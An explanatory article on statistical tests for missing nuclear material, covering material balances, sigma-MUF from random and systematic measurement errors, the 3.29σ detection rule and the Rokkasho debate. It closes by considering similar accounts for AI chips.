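# Statistical Tests of Missing Nuclear Material and Their Use for AI Chip Accounts

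## What a material balance is and what it is meant to detect

Nuclear material accountancy is bookkeeping for uranium, plutonium and thorium. The operator of a plant records how much material the plant held on one date, adds what has come in since, subtracts what has gone out, and compares the result with what staff find and measure on a later date. When the material is a powder or a liquid, the two figures seldom match exactly. The gap may come from imperfect instruments, a bookkeeping mistake or material stuck in a pipe. It may also come from diversion, which is the removal of material from peaceful use for a weapon or an unknown purpose. Inspectors need statistics to judge how large a gap should make them suspect diversion.

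The legal basis for the inspections is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Under the treaty, states negotiate safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants. The document INFCIRC/153 sets out the standard terms for agreements that cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. A state with such an agreement must run its own accounting system, which the IAEA checks. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) treats accountancy as the fundamental safeguards measure, supported by seals, cameras and other forms of containment and surveillance.

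### The balance equation

The IAEA, in the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, defines material unaccounted for (MUF) by an equation with four terms:

MUF = (opening inventory + increases − decreases) − closing inventory

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be present. The opening and closing inventories are physical inventories, which staff take by going through the plant and adding up measured or estimated quantities.

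An illustrative process area starts the year with 60.0 kg of plutonium. It receives 200.0 kg, ships 190.0 kg and discards 2.0 kg as measured waste, so the book inventory at the end of the year is 68.0 kg. Staff measure 67.2 kg at the closing inventory. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 68.0 − 67.2 = 0.8 kg, an apparent loss. If staff had measured 68.5 kg, MUF would have been −0.5 kg, an apparent gain. When measurement error is the cause, a gain is just as possible as a loss.

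The closing inventory of one period is the opening inventory of the next, so adding the MUFs of successive periods helps distinguish a measurement error from a real loss. Suppose that nobody took anything in the example and the closing measurement was 0.8 kg too low. If nothing moves in the next period and staff then measure the true 68.0 kg, the second balance gives 67.2 − 68.0 = −0.8 kg, and the two MUFs add up to zero. If a thief had removed 0.8 kg, the second balance would give zero and the sum would stay at 0.8 kg. The IAEA calls this running sum cumulative MUF, and inspectors track it as well as the MUF for each period.

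Increases and decreases include more than deliveries and shipments. A reactor produces plutonium and burns up uranium, and the operator records both changes. He also records radioactive decay. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of 14.35 years, so about 4.7% of it decays in a year. Known accidental losses and known thefts are entered too, under the IAEA category "other loss". MUF is therefore what remains after the operator has entered every loss he knows about. It also depends on honest entries, since an operator who overstates his discards can remove material without the removal showing up in MUF.

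Every material balance covers a defined area and a defined period. INFCIRC/153 defines a material balance area as one where it is possible to determine the quantity of material in each transfer in or out and, when necessary, the physical inventory inside. Material is measured at key measurement points, typically the entrances, exits and stores. When the IAEA draws the boundaries, it has to relate the size of an area to the accuracy its balance can reach. A smaller area makes a loss easier to locate, but more movements of material then count as transfers and have to be measured. States may ask for a separate area around a process step that involves commercial secrets.

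A material balance covers the time from one physical inventory to the next, called the balance period. In most bulk plants this is about a year, because a proper inventory usually requires stopping the process and cleaning out the equipment.

### Loose material and countable items

Whether a material balance should be exactly zero depends on the form of the material. The IAEA treats material as being in item form as long as it consists of individually identifiable units, such as fuel assemblies, fuel pins or drums. Bulk material is a liquid, gas or powder, or a large number of small units that are not identified individually, such as fuel pellets. Pellets are separate solid objects that could be counted, but they are bulk material because the records track their combined weight rather than each pellet.

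Most reactors and fuel stores are item facilities, where fuel arrives in assemblies and stays in them. The accountant matches a list against the assemblies present. If the list has 157 assemblies (an illustrative number) and the inspector finds 156, measurement error cannot explain the difference. The IAEA holds that MUF in an item area should be zero, and that any other value indicates a problem that needs investigating, though it may be only an accounting mistake.

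Conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants handle nuclear material in bulk, dissolving, mixing, pressing and heating it. The operator weighs containers and has a laboratory analyse samples, and every measurement has some error. Some material also stays in filters and pipes, where the operator can often only estimate the amount from a model. The IAEA therefore expects a non-zero MUF at these plants. A plant that reported exactly zero year after year should make an inspector suspicious, because the most likely explanation would be that somebody had adjusted the entries to make them balance.

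The IAEA therefore applies its statistical evaluation of MUF only to bulk areas. It compares MUF with sigma-MUF, the standard deviation that MUF would have from measurement error alone.

The everyday inventory list shows the same contrast. According to the European Commission's *guidelines for the application of Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005* (2005), which accompanied rules that the Commission has since replaced, the list at a reactor or a store represents what is physically there. In the processing areas of a bulk plant, the list is based on the quantities fed into the process or on preliminary measurements, so between inventories it is partly a forecast.

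A count can confirm that the right number of items is present but not that they are the right items, so an item balance of zero is necessary but not sufficient. The IAEA lists replacing a real fuel assembly with a dummy as one concealment method. Inspectors at item facilities therefore also check the items' identities, measure the radiation they give off, and verify that nobody has opened them. Many sites hold both items and bulk material such as powder or solution. At these sites, the IAEA may put the storage and assembly of finished fuel items in one balance area and the bulk material in another, so that the zero-balance requirement applies wherever it can.

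### How much, how soon and with what certainty

No measurement can rule out the loss of a gram, so an accounting system needs a target for how large a loss it should detect. The IAEA's target is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It allows for losses in conversion and manufacture, and is not the same as a critical mass. The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. About 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment contains that much, as does 125 kg at 20%.

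The deadlines follow from the conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon. The 2001 edition of the glossary gave the IAEA's standard timeliness goals in months. The quantities and conversion times in the table are the same in both editions. "Direct-use" material could go into an explosive without transmutation in a reactor or further enrichment.

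| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Standard timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-use, unirradiated: separated plutonium, uranium-233, highly enriched uranium | 8 kg plutonium; 8 kg uranium-233; 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as compounds or scrap | One month |
| Direct-use, irradiated: for example plutonium in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
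| Indirect-use: low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium; thorium | 75 kg uranium-235 (or 10 t natural or 20 t depleted uranium); 20 t thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The last two columns match only loosely. The IAEA estimates that a state diverting plutonium metal could have weapon parts ready in ten days, well within the one-month goal. The goal suits plutonium oxide or nitrate better.

A balance that closes once a year is also too infrequent to meet a one-month goal, so the IAEA splits its inspection goal into two parts. The quantity part concerns the loss of a significant quantity over a whole balance period. Inspectors use the full balance to detect this, including protracted diversion, in which somebody removes small amounts that add up. The timeliness part concerns abrupt diversion, the removal of a significant quantity at once. To detect that, inspectors return between the annual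 inventories and verify part of the holdings. These interim visits are workable for material in cans and drums but less so for material inside a running process, which is the main reason large bulk plants adopted more frequent balances.

Detection probability is the chance that the inspectors' work reveals a diversion of a stated amount when one has occurred. In 2001 the IAEA used 90% for its "high" setting and 20% for its "low" one. False-alarm probability is the chance that the statistics signal a loss when nobody has taken anything. The IAEA usually set it at 5% or less to limit the number of false leads inspectors must investigate. Testing 100 balance areas with no diversion once a year at the 5% level would still produce five false alarms a year on average. The IAEA chose the detection figures in advance to decide how many items to sample, so they don't measure how many diversions its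 inspectors actually catch. Whether a particular plant's balance can detect a diversion of 8 kg of plutonium with 90% probability depends on how its sigma-MUF compares with 8 kg.

The 2001 deadlines rested on the pessimistic assumption that the state already had hidden facilities, with tested processes, ready to convert whatever it diverted. The IAEA later found grounds to drop this assumption for many countries. A state may accept an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. If the IAEA then finds no sign of diversion and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country, it can draw the "broader conclusion" and move the state to integrated safeguards. Anyone planning to divert material there would first have to build the missing facilities, which would take time and might attract notice, so the IAEA allowed longer timeliness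 goals for such states. It could also do less checking at certain plants than the standard criteria prescribed.

Since then the approach has been tailored more to each state. The IAEA now describes a process in which analysts work out the plausible paths by which a given state could acquire weapon material, and planners set the frequency and intensity of inspections to match. The definition of detection time has changed accordingly, from the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery in 2001 to an estimate of the time available for detecting a step on one of those paths by 2022. The longer deadlines for accountancy at declared plants depend on a judgement about undeclared ones, and are too long if that judgement is wrong.

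### Who measures, who reports and who checks

The operator divides the plant into balance areas, measures every transfer, takes the physical inventory, closes the balance and tests the resulting MUF against its uncertainty. The state authority collects the operators' accounts, runs the MUF test again, sends reports to the IAEA and arranges access for inspectors. The IAEA then independently verifies the records and reports and tests MUF a third time to see whether legitimate measurement error can explain it. All three run the test because the operator wants to know whether an employee is stealing, the state wants to know whether an operator is careless or dishonest, and the IAEA has to allow for the possibility that the state itself is diverting material. Since the state also supplies the reports, the IAEA needs measurements of its own.

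In the European Union, the European Commission does much of what a national authority does elsewhere. The Euratom Treaty obliges it to make sure that civil nuclear material is not diverted from its intended uses, and it has its own inspectors for this. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) sets out the current rules. It took effect on 6 July 2025 and, as the European Commission (2025) announced, replaced Regulation 302/2005. The old reporting forms stay in use until 16 October 2028.

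Under the new regulation, operators normally report every inventory change monthly, within 15 days of the month's end, and they send a report even when nothing has moved. They take a physical inventory each calendar year, no more than 14 months after the last one. Within 30 days of it they submit a material balance report, which lists the terms of the balance equation: opening physical inventory, changes, closing book inventory, closing physical inventory, and MUF. Bulk plants must also keep the results of their own tests of whether the balance is acceptable. An operator who believes that material may have gone missing must send a special report without delay. The European Commission may pass all this information to the IAEA. The Commission defines MUF as the difference between physical and book inventory, in that order. Read literally, this reverses the IAEA's sign, so a loss is negative.

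### Why people want a similar account for AI chips

AI accelerators are the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. They can be compared with plutonium because few firms can make them and the most capable AI systems need very large numbers of them. Governments that restrict their export want to know whether chips sold to one buyer end up with another, and any international agreement to limit AI development would need some check on how much hardware each party holds. Researchers have proposed chip accounts for these purposes, but no international account exists. No agency receives national chip reports or closes a balance, and no treaty defines a significant quantity of computing power, so we can only infer how the nuclear methods would perform on chips. Under the nuclear definitions, a chip with a serial number seems to count as an item, and its balance should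 be zero. But chips burn out, and their owners scrap, resell and sometimes smuggle them, so a chip may be missing from its rack for any of several reasons, most of them innocent.

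## How measurement errors add up to the uncertainty of a balance

To judge a MUF, an inspector needs sigma-MUF, the spread in MUF that measurement error alone would produce. Accountants can't repeat the same year many times to observe this spread, so they calculate it from the accuracy of the individual measurements.

### Random and systematic error

The calculation starts from a model of a single measurement. The usual one, which Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, attributes to long-standing IAEA practice, is multiplicative:

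observed = true × (1 + R + S)

R is the random error and S is the systematic error, both as fractions of the true value. Shoman, of Sandia National Laboratories, treats R and S as draws from normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations r and s. If r is 0.01, random error typically moves a reading by 1% of the true value.

R changes with every measurement, for example because the sample came from a slightly richer part of the drum or the detector happened to register a few more counts. S stays the same from one measurement to the next. If a technician calibrates a scale against a reference weight that is slightly off, the scale will read too high for every drum, or too low for every drum, until the next calibration. The operator can estimate this bias and subtract it, but the estimate has its own error, and S is the error that remains after the correction.

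Many errors fall between random and systematic. The IAEA (1982), in a manual of statistical methods for safeguards, illustrates this with six fuel pellets. One laboratory analyses three of them on a single occasion, and a second laboratory analyses the other three on three different occasions. All six results share any bias in the analytical method. The first three also share the first laboratory's bias, and each of the last three has an error specific to its occasion. In the manual, an error shared by only some of the measurements is called a "short-term systematic error". The label depends on which measurements are considered. Among the first laboratory's three pellets alone, that laboratory's bias would be an ordinary systematic error, since all three results contain it.

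### A hundred batches

A hypothetical plant receives 100 batches of 10 kg in a year, 1,000 kg in all. Each measurement has a 1% random error, and all the measurements share a 0.5% systematic error.

The random error on one batch is typically 0.1 kg. Some batches read high and others low, so the errors partly cancel when the accountant adds the batches up. If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add. One batch has a variance of 0.1² = 0.01 kg², so a hundred batches have a total variance of 1 kg² and a standard deviation of 1 kg. A hundred times as much material therefore has ten times the random error.

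The systematic error has no such cancellation. A scale that reads 0.5% high adds 0.05 kg to each batch, and after 100 batches it has added 5 kg. The two kinds of error are independent of each other, so they combine as √(1² + 5²) = 5.1 kg. For n batches of x kg each, the general formula is:

variance of the total = n·x²·r² + n²·x²·s²

Systematic error dominates in large plants because the second term grows with n². On a single batch, the systematic error was half the size of the random error, but it accounts for 96% of the variance of the total. According to the IAEA manual, "Merely making more measurements will not help." Splitting the same 1,000 kg into 1,000 batches of 1 kg, for example, would cut the random part to 0.3 kg but leave the systematic part at 5 kg.

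Recalibration can reduce the systematic error. If the operator recalibrates after every 25 batches, and each calibration has an independent 0.5% error, each group of 250 kg has a systematic error of 1.25 kg. The errors of the four groups combine to 2.5 kg, half the earlier figure. Recalibration does not reduce any error that the calibrations share, such as the error from a faulty reference weight that the technician uses each time.

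### Adding outputs and inventories

MUF is the opening inventory plus inputs, minus outputs and the closing inventory. Measuring an output 5 kg too low raises MUF by 5 kg, as does measuring an input 5 kg too high. When different instruments measure the terms, the variances of their errors add, including those of the subtracted terms.

Inventories need more care, since the same instrument often measures the opening and closing inventory. If it reads 0.5% high on both dates, it overstates both amounts, and most of the overstatement disappears when the accountant takes one from the other. Shoman's derivation captures this in a covariance term, which is negative. With C₀ for the opening inventory and C₁ for the closing one, each measured once:

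variance of (C₀ − C₁) = C₀²(r² + s²) + C₁²(r² + s²) − 2·C₀·C₁·s²

The last term is the covariance. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, write the same result in a form that is easier to interpret:

variance of (C₀ − C₁) = (C₀² + C₁²)·r² + (C₁ − C₀)²·s²

The random errors on both dates contribute in full to the uncertainty of the balance. The systematic error applies only to the change in inventory, so it cancels if the inventory has not changed.

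Suppose the illustrative plant opens the year with 200 kg and ships 990 kg, so it should close with 210 kg. All material is in 10 kg batches with the same percentage errors as before, and separate instruments measure inputs, outputs and inventories.

| Term | Amount | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,000 kg | 1.00 kg | 5.00 kg |
| Outputs | 990 kg | 0.99 kg | 4.95 kg |
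| Opening and closing inventories, same calibration | 200 kg and 210 kg | 0.64 kg | 0.05 kg |
| All terms combined | | 1.55 kg | 7.04 kg |

Sigma-MUF is √(1.55² + 7.04²) = 7.2 kg. If the material were plutonium, the plant's ordinary measurement error would be nearly as large as the 8 kg significant quantity, before anyone chose an alarm threshold.

Systematic errors cancel between inventories only if the calibration stays the same. If the operator recalibrates the inventory instrument during the year, the two inventories have independent systematic errors, and that entry in the table rises from 0.05 kg to 1.45 kg. Recalibration therefore reduces the error of a long series of deliveries but increases the error of a difference between two inventories.

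The same reasoning applies to the whole balance. The IAEA manual's procedure is to add up everything each instrument measured, counting inputs and opening inventory as positive and outputs and closing inventory as negative, then multiply each total by that instrument's systematic error and square the result. For random errors, the squaring comes before the adding. If one instrument under one calibration measured every term in the table, its signed total would be 1,000 + 200 − 990 − 210 = 0, so the systematic error would cancel and sigma-MUF would be 1.55 kg. Plants can seldom measure everything this way, because powder comes in, pellets go out, and each form needs its own method.

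Some items contribute no error to the balance. A drum that stays in the store all year with the same recorded weight appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so even its random error cancels. The manual tells accountants to delete such items before they calculate the variance. If the operator reweighs the drum and records the new weight, the drum has to be included in the calculation again.

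### Two worked plants

The IAEA manual applies the procedure to a plant that makes uranium fuel from 240,000 kg of uranium in oxide powder. Sigma-MUF comes to 212 kg, or 0.089% of the input. Random error alone would give about 61 kg and systematic error alone about 203 kg. Nearly all the random error comes from dirty scrap and grinder sludge, which are hard to sample and analyse accurately, although the plant holds only 11,200 kg of them. Their systematic errors cancel because the opening and closing amounts are equal. The 1,200 kg of solid waste is 0.5% of the input, but its systematic error of 4.6% produces about 7% of the variance.

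The second plant mixes plutonium with uranium. It receives 1,536 kg of plutonium during a one-year balance period, in 768 containers that the manual groups into 24 batches. Staff weigh each container, take four samples from each batch and analyse every sample twice, for a total of 192 analyses. Each analysis has a random error of 0.4%, which averaging over all 192 reduces to about 0.03%, or 0.44 kg for the year's input. The random error of the weighing adds almost nothing. The laboratory also has a short-term systematic error of 0.13%, which shifts twice during the year and contributes 1.15 kg, and a long-term systematic error of 0.07%, which contributes 1.08 kg. Both systematic errors are less than a third of the random error of one analysis, but each contributes more than twice as much as the random error to the error of the total.

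For the whole plutonium balance, the random errors combine to 0.67 kg, the short-term systematic errors to 1.83 kg and the long-term ones to 2.63 kg. Together they give a sigma-MUF of 3.28 kg, or 0.213% of the input. If the plant carried out twice as many measurements of every kind, the random variance would halve, but sigma-MUF would fall only to 3.24 kg. Improving the pellet measurements would reduce it more, since two long-term systematic errors there, one in sampling and one in analysis, make up half of the total variance.

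The manual also gives an example in which the plant assumes that the incoming powder is always 87.5% plutonium instead of analysing it. This removes the random error of the analysis but leaves a larger systematic error, because the true average may not be 87.5%. Sigma-MUF rises to about 4.8 kg.

The two plants' uncertainties are similar as percentages of throughput but differ as fractions of a significant quantity. If the uranium were enriched to 4% (an illustrative figure), 212 kg of it would contain 8.5 kg of uranium-235, about 11% of the 75 kg significant quantity. The plutonium plant's 3.28 kg is about 40% of the significant quantity for plutonium.

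### Where the error figures come from

These calculations require values for r and s. The first source is the *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials*, which Shoman describes as reference values of random and systematic error for different measurement systems and materials. They are useful for planning a plant that has no measurement history, and an inspector can compare an operator's claimed accuracy with them. However, a target is the level a method ought to reach, and a particular laboratory may do better or worse.

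A second approach, which metrologists call bottom-up, works from the physics of the instrument. Its standard reference is the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*. The analyst lists everything that enters the result, such as the count rate, the slope of the calibration line and the correction for the thickness of the container, then estimates the error in each and works out how far it shifts the result. The weakness of this approach is that it can include only the errors the analyst has thought of.

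The third approach, top-down, uses disagreements between actual measurements. Inspectors remeasure a random selection of the operator's items. The operator often has a sample analysed chemically in a laboratory, while the inspector usually measures the item at the plant with a portable radiation detector. Bonner and colleagues, most of whom worked at the IAEA, describe how to separate the two parties' errors using such pairs of measurements, even though neither party measures any item twice.

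Suppose the operator and the inspector both measure the same ten drums. The drums hold different amounts, so both sets of readings rise and fall together. The covariance of the two sets therefore estimates how much the true amounts vary. Subtracting it from the variance of the inspector's readings gives an estimate of the inspector's random error variance, and the same subtraction works for the operator. This is called Grubbs' estimator. The analyst looks for systematic error by comparing one inspection with the next. If the averages differ by more than the random errors and the differences between drums can explain, the excess comes from errors that stayed constant within each inspection. The method assumes that the operator has reported honestly.

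Top-down estimates of measurement error are often larger than bottom-up ones. Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, give the example of the enrichment meter, a detector that infers the share of uranium-235 from the rate of one particular gamma ray. Its random error ranges from less than 0.5% to about 1% in bottom-up budgets, but from 2% to 4% in comparisons with operators' values for drums of uranium oxide. The drum figures are for the mass of uranium-235, so they also include weighing error, but the random weighing error listed in the IAEA manual for powder and pellets is below 0.1%, far too small to explain the gap. Specialists call the unexplained part "dark uncertainty". One likely source is material that isn't uniform or containers that differ from those used in calibration. A thicker drum wall, for example, shifts every reading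 of that drum by the same amount, so repeating the measurement would not reveal the error.

Bonner and colleagues used simulation to measure the errors in top-down estimates. With five inspections of ten items each, the estimate of the operator's random error had a relative standard deviation of between 8% and 37%, depending on the shape of the error distribution. For the systematic error, it was about 50% regardless of the shape. With two inspections of five items, even the random error was uncertain by about 50%. The systematic error is harder to estimate because fifty items from five inspections give fifty examples of random error but only five of systematic error. This uncertainty matters because systematic error dominates sigma-MUF. If the 0.5% systematic error in the hundred-batch example could be 0.25% or 0.75%, the uncertainty of the inputs could be 2.7 kg or 7.6 kg instead of 5.1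 kg.

With small samples, Grubbs' estimator can also give a negative value for a variance, which can never be negative. Bonner and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method that rules this out. The analyst states a plausible range for each error, simulates 100,000 sets of paired measurements with errors drawn from those ranges, and keeps the 1% of simulations that most resemble the real data. The analyst then takes the errors used in those simulations as the credible values. In tests, intervals built to contain the true value 95% of the time did so, even when the errors were not normally distributed. They contained it only about 90% of the time when the true errors came from a range 1.3 times wider than the analyst had assumed, so the method still depends somewhat on a good initial guess.

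To test how this affects the detection of theft, the same researchers simulated a loss spread over four months of a year. A test on the running total of MUF detected the loss with a probability of 50% when the error values were exactly right. They then let the random error vary by 30% and the systematic error by 50%, as their earlier results suggested. The detection probability now ranged from 11% to 92%, so a single quoted figure for this test would have meant little. Some sequential tests stayed above 96%.

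The IAEA manual reaches a similar judgement by distinguishing the standard deviation that an operator calculates from the actual one, which nobody knows. It lists ordinary reasons why the two differ. An operator may treat an assumed plutonium content as if it had no error, overlook an item that appears in both receipts and closing inventory, or make an arithmetic mistake. The manual advises inspectors to compare the calculated figure with experience at similar plants and to investigate a large discrepancy.

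### MAPIT, an open tool, and its shortcuts

Anyone can try these calculations with MAPIT, the Material Accountancy Performance Indicator Toolkit, which Sandia publishes as a free Python package under a permissive licence. It has a graphical interface for people who do not write code. The user supplies a plant's true flows and inventories, usually from a simulation, along with the random and systematic error at each key measurement point and the length of the balance period. MAPIT then simulates many sets of measurements and calculates MUF and sigma-MUF for each period. It also shows how much each location contributes to the uncertainty and offers several tests for a loss.

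The 2024 version gives each location one systematic error for the whole data set, as if no instrument were ever recalibrated. The user's guide describes how to avoid this by splitting the data and processing each piece separately. The sigma-MUF calculation contains two further simplifications.

MAPIT leaves out the covariance between opening and closing inventories, even though its documentation derives the term. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, the online version of the theory, justifies the omission as more conservative and closer to what accountants do in practice. The missing term is negative when the calibration has not changed between the two inventories, so leaving it out makes sigma-MUF too large. In the illustrative balance, sigma-MUF rises only from 7.2 kg to 7.3 kg, because the plant processes five times as much material as it stores. If the plant held 1,000 kg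 at the start and 1,010 kg at the end, sigma-MUF would be 7.3 kg with the covariance and 10.2 kg without it. The omission is conservative in that it guards against claiming too much accuracy, but an inspector who compares MUF with an inflated sigma-MUF will attribute larger losses to measurement error.

The second simplification has a greater effect. MAPIT adds up the flow through a location over the whole period and applies the random error to that total, as if the plant had measured it once. For the 100 batches, this gives a random error of 1% of 1,000 kg, or 10 kg, compared with 1 kg in the batch-by-batch calculation. Combining this with the 5 kg of systematic error raises the uncertainty of the inputs from 5.1 kg to 11.2 kg. With both simplifications, sigma-MUF for the full illustrative balance is 16.1 kg, more than twice the correct 7.2 kg.

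In one of the guide's exercises, random and systematic error are each set to 3% and contribute equally to the uncertainty of the balance. In a plant that measured many batches, the random share would be much smaller. The exercise's treatment would be right for a plant that made only one measurement per period, and it is nearly right when a single large transfer dominates.

MAPIT instead simulates measurements with a new random error at every time step. With one batch per step, the simulated totals for the 100 batches should therefore scatter by about 5.1 kg, while the formula gives them an uncertainty of 11.2 kg. A user can check for this mismatch by comparing the spread of the simulated MUFs with the reported sigma-MUF. Sandia National Laboratories also notes that repeated measurements should reduce the error terms by about 1/n. This is correct for the variance of the random part, but repetition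 doesn't reduce the systematic part, so applying the reduction to both would understate the uncertainty.

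## When a single balance counts as significant

Once accountants have calculated sigma-MUF, an inspector can ask whether a plant's MUF is larger than measurement error would plausibly produce. The standard method is a hypothesis test on one balance. MUF should scatter around zero if nobody has taken any material, and around M if somebody has taken an amount M. In its 1982 manual, the IAEA assumes that the scatter follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, sigma-MUF (σ in the formulas below), in both cases.

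### The alarm threshold and the 3.29σ rule

The inspector starts by choosing a false-alarm probability, usually 5%. In a normal distribution, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, so the inspector raises an alarm when

MUF > 1.645σ

The test is one-sided because removing material can only increase MUF. A large apparent gain also needs an explanation, but it isn't a sign that material left the plant during the period.

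Now suppose that somebody has taken M. MUF then equals M plus the measurement error, so the alarm goes off if the error is greater than 1.645σ − M. The probability of this is

detection probability = Φ(M/σ − 1.645)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its average. When M is zero, the formula gives 5%, the false-alarm probability. When M equals the threshold, it gives only 50%, because the measurement error is as likely to lower MUF as to raise it. Since Φ(1.645) is 95%, a detection probability of 95% requires M/σ to be twice 1.645:

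M = 3.29σ

Half of the 3.29σ limits false alarms to 5%, and the other half limits missed losses to 5%. If the inspector accepts a 90% chance of detection at the same false alarm rate, the detectable loss falls to 2.93σ.

In the example of the hundred batches, σ was 5.1 kg. If the rest of the balance had no measurement error, the threshold would be 8.4 kg, slightly more than the 8 kg significant quantity for plutonium. Inspectors would detect an 8 kg loss about 47% of the time. A loss would have to reach about 16.8 kg for them to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

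The IAEA manual gives an example of a smaller loss at its plutonium fuel plant, where σ is 3.28 kg. If somebody takes 3 kg in a year, the test has a 23% probability of detecting it. By the same formula, the probability for 8 kg is 79%, which is below the IAEA's 90% setting even though the plant's sigma-MUF is only 0.2% of its input.

Inspectors often run more than one test on the data from an inspection, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Two independent tests at 5% each would give at least one false alarm almost 10% of the time. To keep the total at 5%, they would have to run each test at about 2.5%, which raises the threshold for MUF to 1.955σ. At the plutonium fuel plant, this would reduce the probability of detecting an 8 kg loss from 79% to 69%.

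### Miller's calculation for Rokkasho

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the 3.29σ rule to Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, whose safeguards were still being planned. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates the plutonium, and Rokkasho's capacity is 800 tonnes of fuel a year. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) recounts the calculation. Miller assumed one physical inventory a year and used 1%, the IAEA's figure at the time for the expected measurement uncertainty at such plants. The smallest loss that accountancy could be expected to detect was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities.

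Dividing 246 kg by 3.29 gives a σ of about 75 kg, which is 1% of a yearly throughput of roughly 7,500 kg of plutonium. Applying the 1% to the whole year's throughput is valid if most of the error is systematic.

| Balance | σ | Alarm threshold | Probability of detecting an 8 kg loss | Loss with a 95% detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium fuel plant in the IAEA manual | 3.28 kg | 5.4 kg | 79% | 10.8 kg |
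| Hundred batches, inputs only (illustrative) | 5.1 kg | 8.4 kg | 47% | 16.8 kg |
| Full balance of the same plant (illustrative) | 7.2 kg | 11.8 kg | 30% | 23.7 kg |
| Rokkasho, on Miller's assumptions | 75 kg | 123 kg | 6% | 246 kg |

On these assumptions, the annual balance at Rokkasho would set off the alarm 6% of the time after an 8 kg loss, compared with 5% of the time with no loss. To detect an 8 kg loss with 95% probability, the plant would need a σ of 2.4 kg, or about 0.03% of its throughput.

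Inspectors would raise an alarm at a MUF of 123 kg. A real loss of that size would trigger the alarm half the time, while they would seldom miss a loss of 246 kg. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes the 246 kg as the amount a diversion must exceed before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that it had happened. This conflates the MUF that raises an alarm with the loss that inspectors would seldom miss. Neither figure gives the probability that a diversion has taken place, which also depends on how common diversions are.

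The IAEA once officially called this limit, 3.29σ, a plant's "expected accountancy capability". It used the limit to set an "accountancy verification goal", a relaxed target based on what current measurement methods could detect at the plant. A large plant could therefore meet this goal even when its balance could not reveal the loss of a significant quantity.

Lyman found no mention of this goal in the IAEA's revised 1991 inspection criteria or in the 2001 edition of its glossary. Some observers saw its removal as a move towards stricter standards, since the significant quantity was then the only target. Lyman suggests that it could also have been a way to hide how poorly conventional accountancy performed. Dropping the goal didn't make any measurement more accurate, and it deprived outsiders of a figure for how large a loss each plant's accounts could miss.

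### The argument over the detection goals

Whether Miller's result amounts to a failure depends on whether the IAEA's goals are binding. If they are only guidelines, a plant that cannot meet them has broken no rule. An advisory group of safeguards experts proposed the numbers in 1977. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that the group described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and that the IAEA accepted them on that basis.

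Miller thought it reasonable to treat them as performance criteria anyway. He argued that the credibility of international safeguards depended on them, and that they would lead states to run national accounting systems strict enough to deter theft by employees. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives him some support. It defines the quantity part of the inspection goal as the work the IAEA must do to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity during the balance period. If the balance at a large plant can't support that conclusion, the IAEA has to base it on other evidence.

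Outsiders have few ways to check whether it does. FDD (2017), a research institute in Washington, notes that the guidelines for integrated safeguards still set minimum quantity and timeliness goals for plants and states. But the IAEA's annual implementation report no longer includes the results.

Cochran argues that the goals would be too lax even if every plant met them. He and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council had earlier proposed cutting the significant quantities for weapon-usable material by a factor of about eight, which would lower the threshold for plutonium to 1 kg. With a σ of 5.1 kg, the test would detect a 1 kg loss only 7% of the time. He also points out that the one-month deadline would leave diplomats too little time to stop a state from making a weapon.

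Cochran estimates that inventory differences at reprocessing plants are around 0.5% to 1% of throughput, and concludes that a state with a large plant could divert a significant quantity (8 kg of plutonium, about enough for one bomb) in about a month without detection. His large plant handles about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so if those percentages represent σ, then σ is 40 to 80 kg. The annual test would then detect a single 8 kg diversion 6% to 7% of the time, which supports his conclusion. If the state took 8 kg every month, it would remove 96 kg over the year, and the test would detect the loss 33% to 77% of the time.

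### More alarms in exchange for fewer missed losses

Lyman also objects to the 5% false-alarm rate. Lowering the threshold would catch more losses, but the IAEA has been reluctant to accept the extra false alarms. He thinks it should have become more willing to do so after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the public came to accept occasional false alarms from more sensitive airport screening for the sake of security.

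How much a lower threshold would help depends on σ. The table gives the probability of detecting an 8 kg loss at different false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm probability | σ = 3.28 kg | σ = 5.1 kg | σ = 75 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 22% | 1% |
| 5% | 79% | 47% | 6% |
| 10% | 88% | 61% | 12% |
| 20% | 94% | 77% | 23% |

At a plant with a σ of 5.1 kg, doubling the false alarm rate from 5% to 10% raises detection by 14 percentage points, so Lyman has a good case there. At Rokkasho, the detection rate rises by almost the same amount as the false alarm rate. Inspectors there could detect more 8 kg losses only by raising alarms more often whether or not anything was missing. His proposal would therefore do least at the large plants that worry him most, where only a smaller σ would help.

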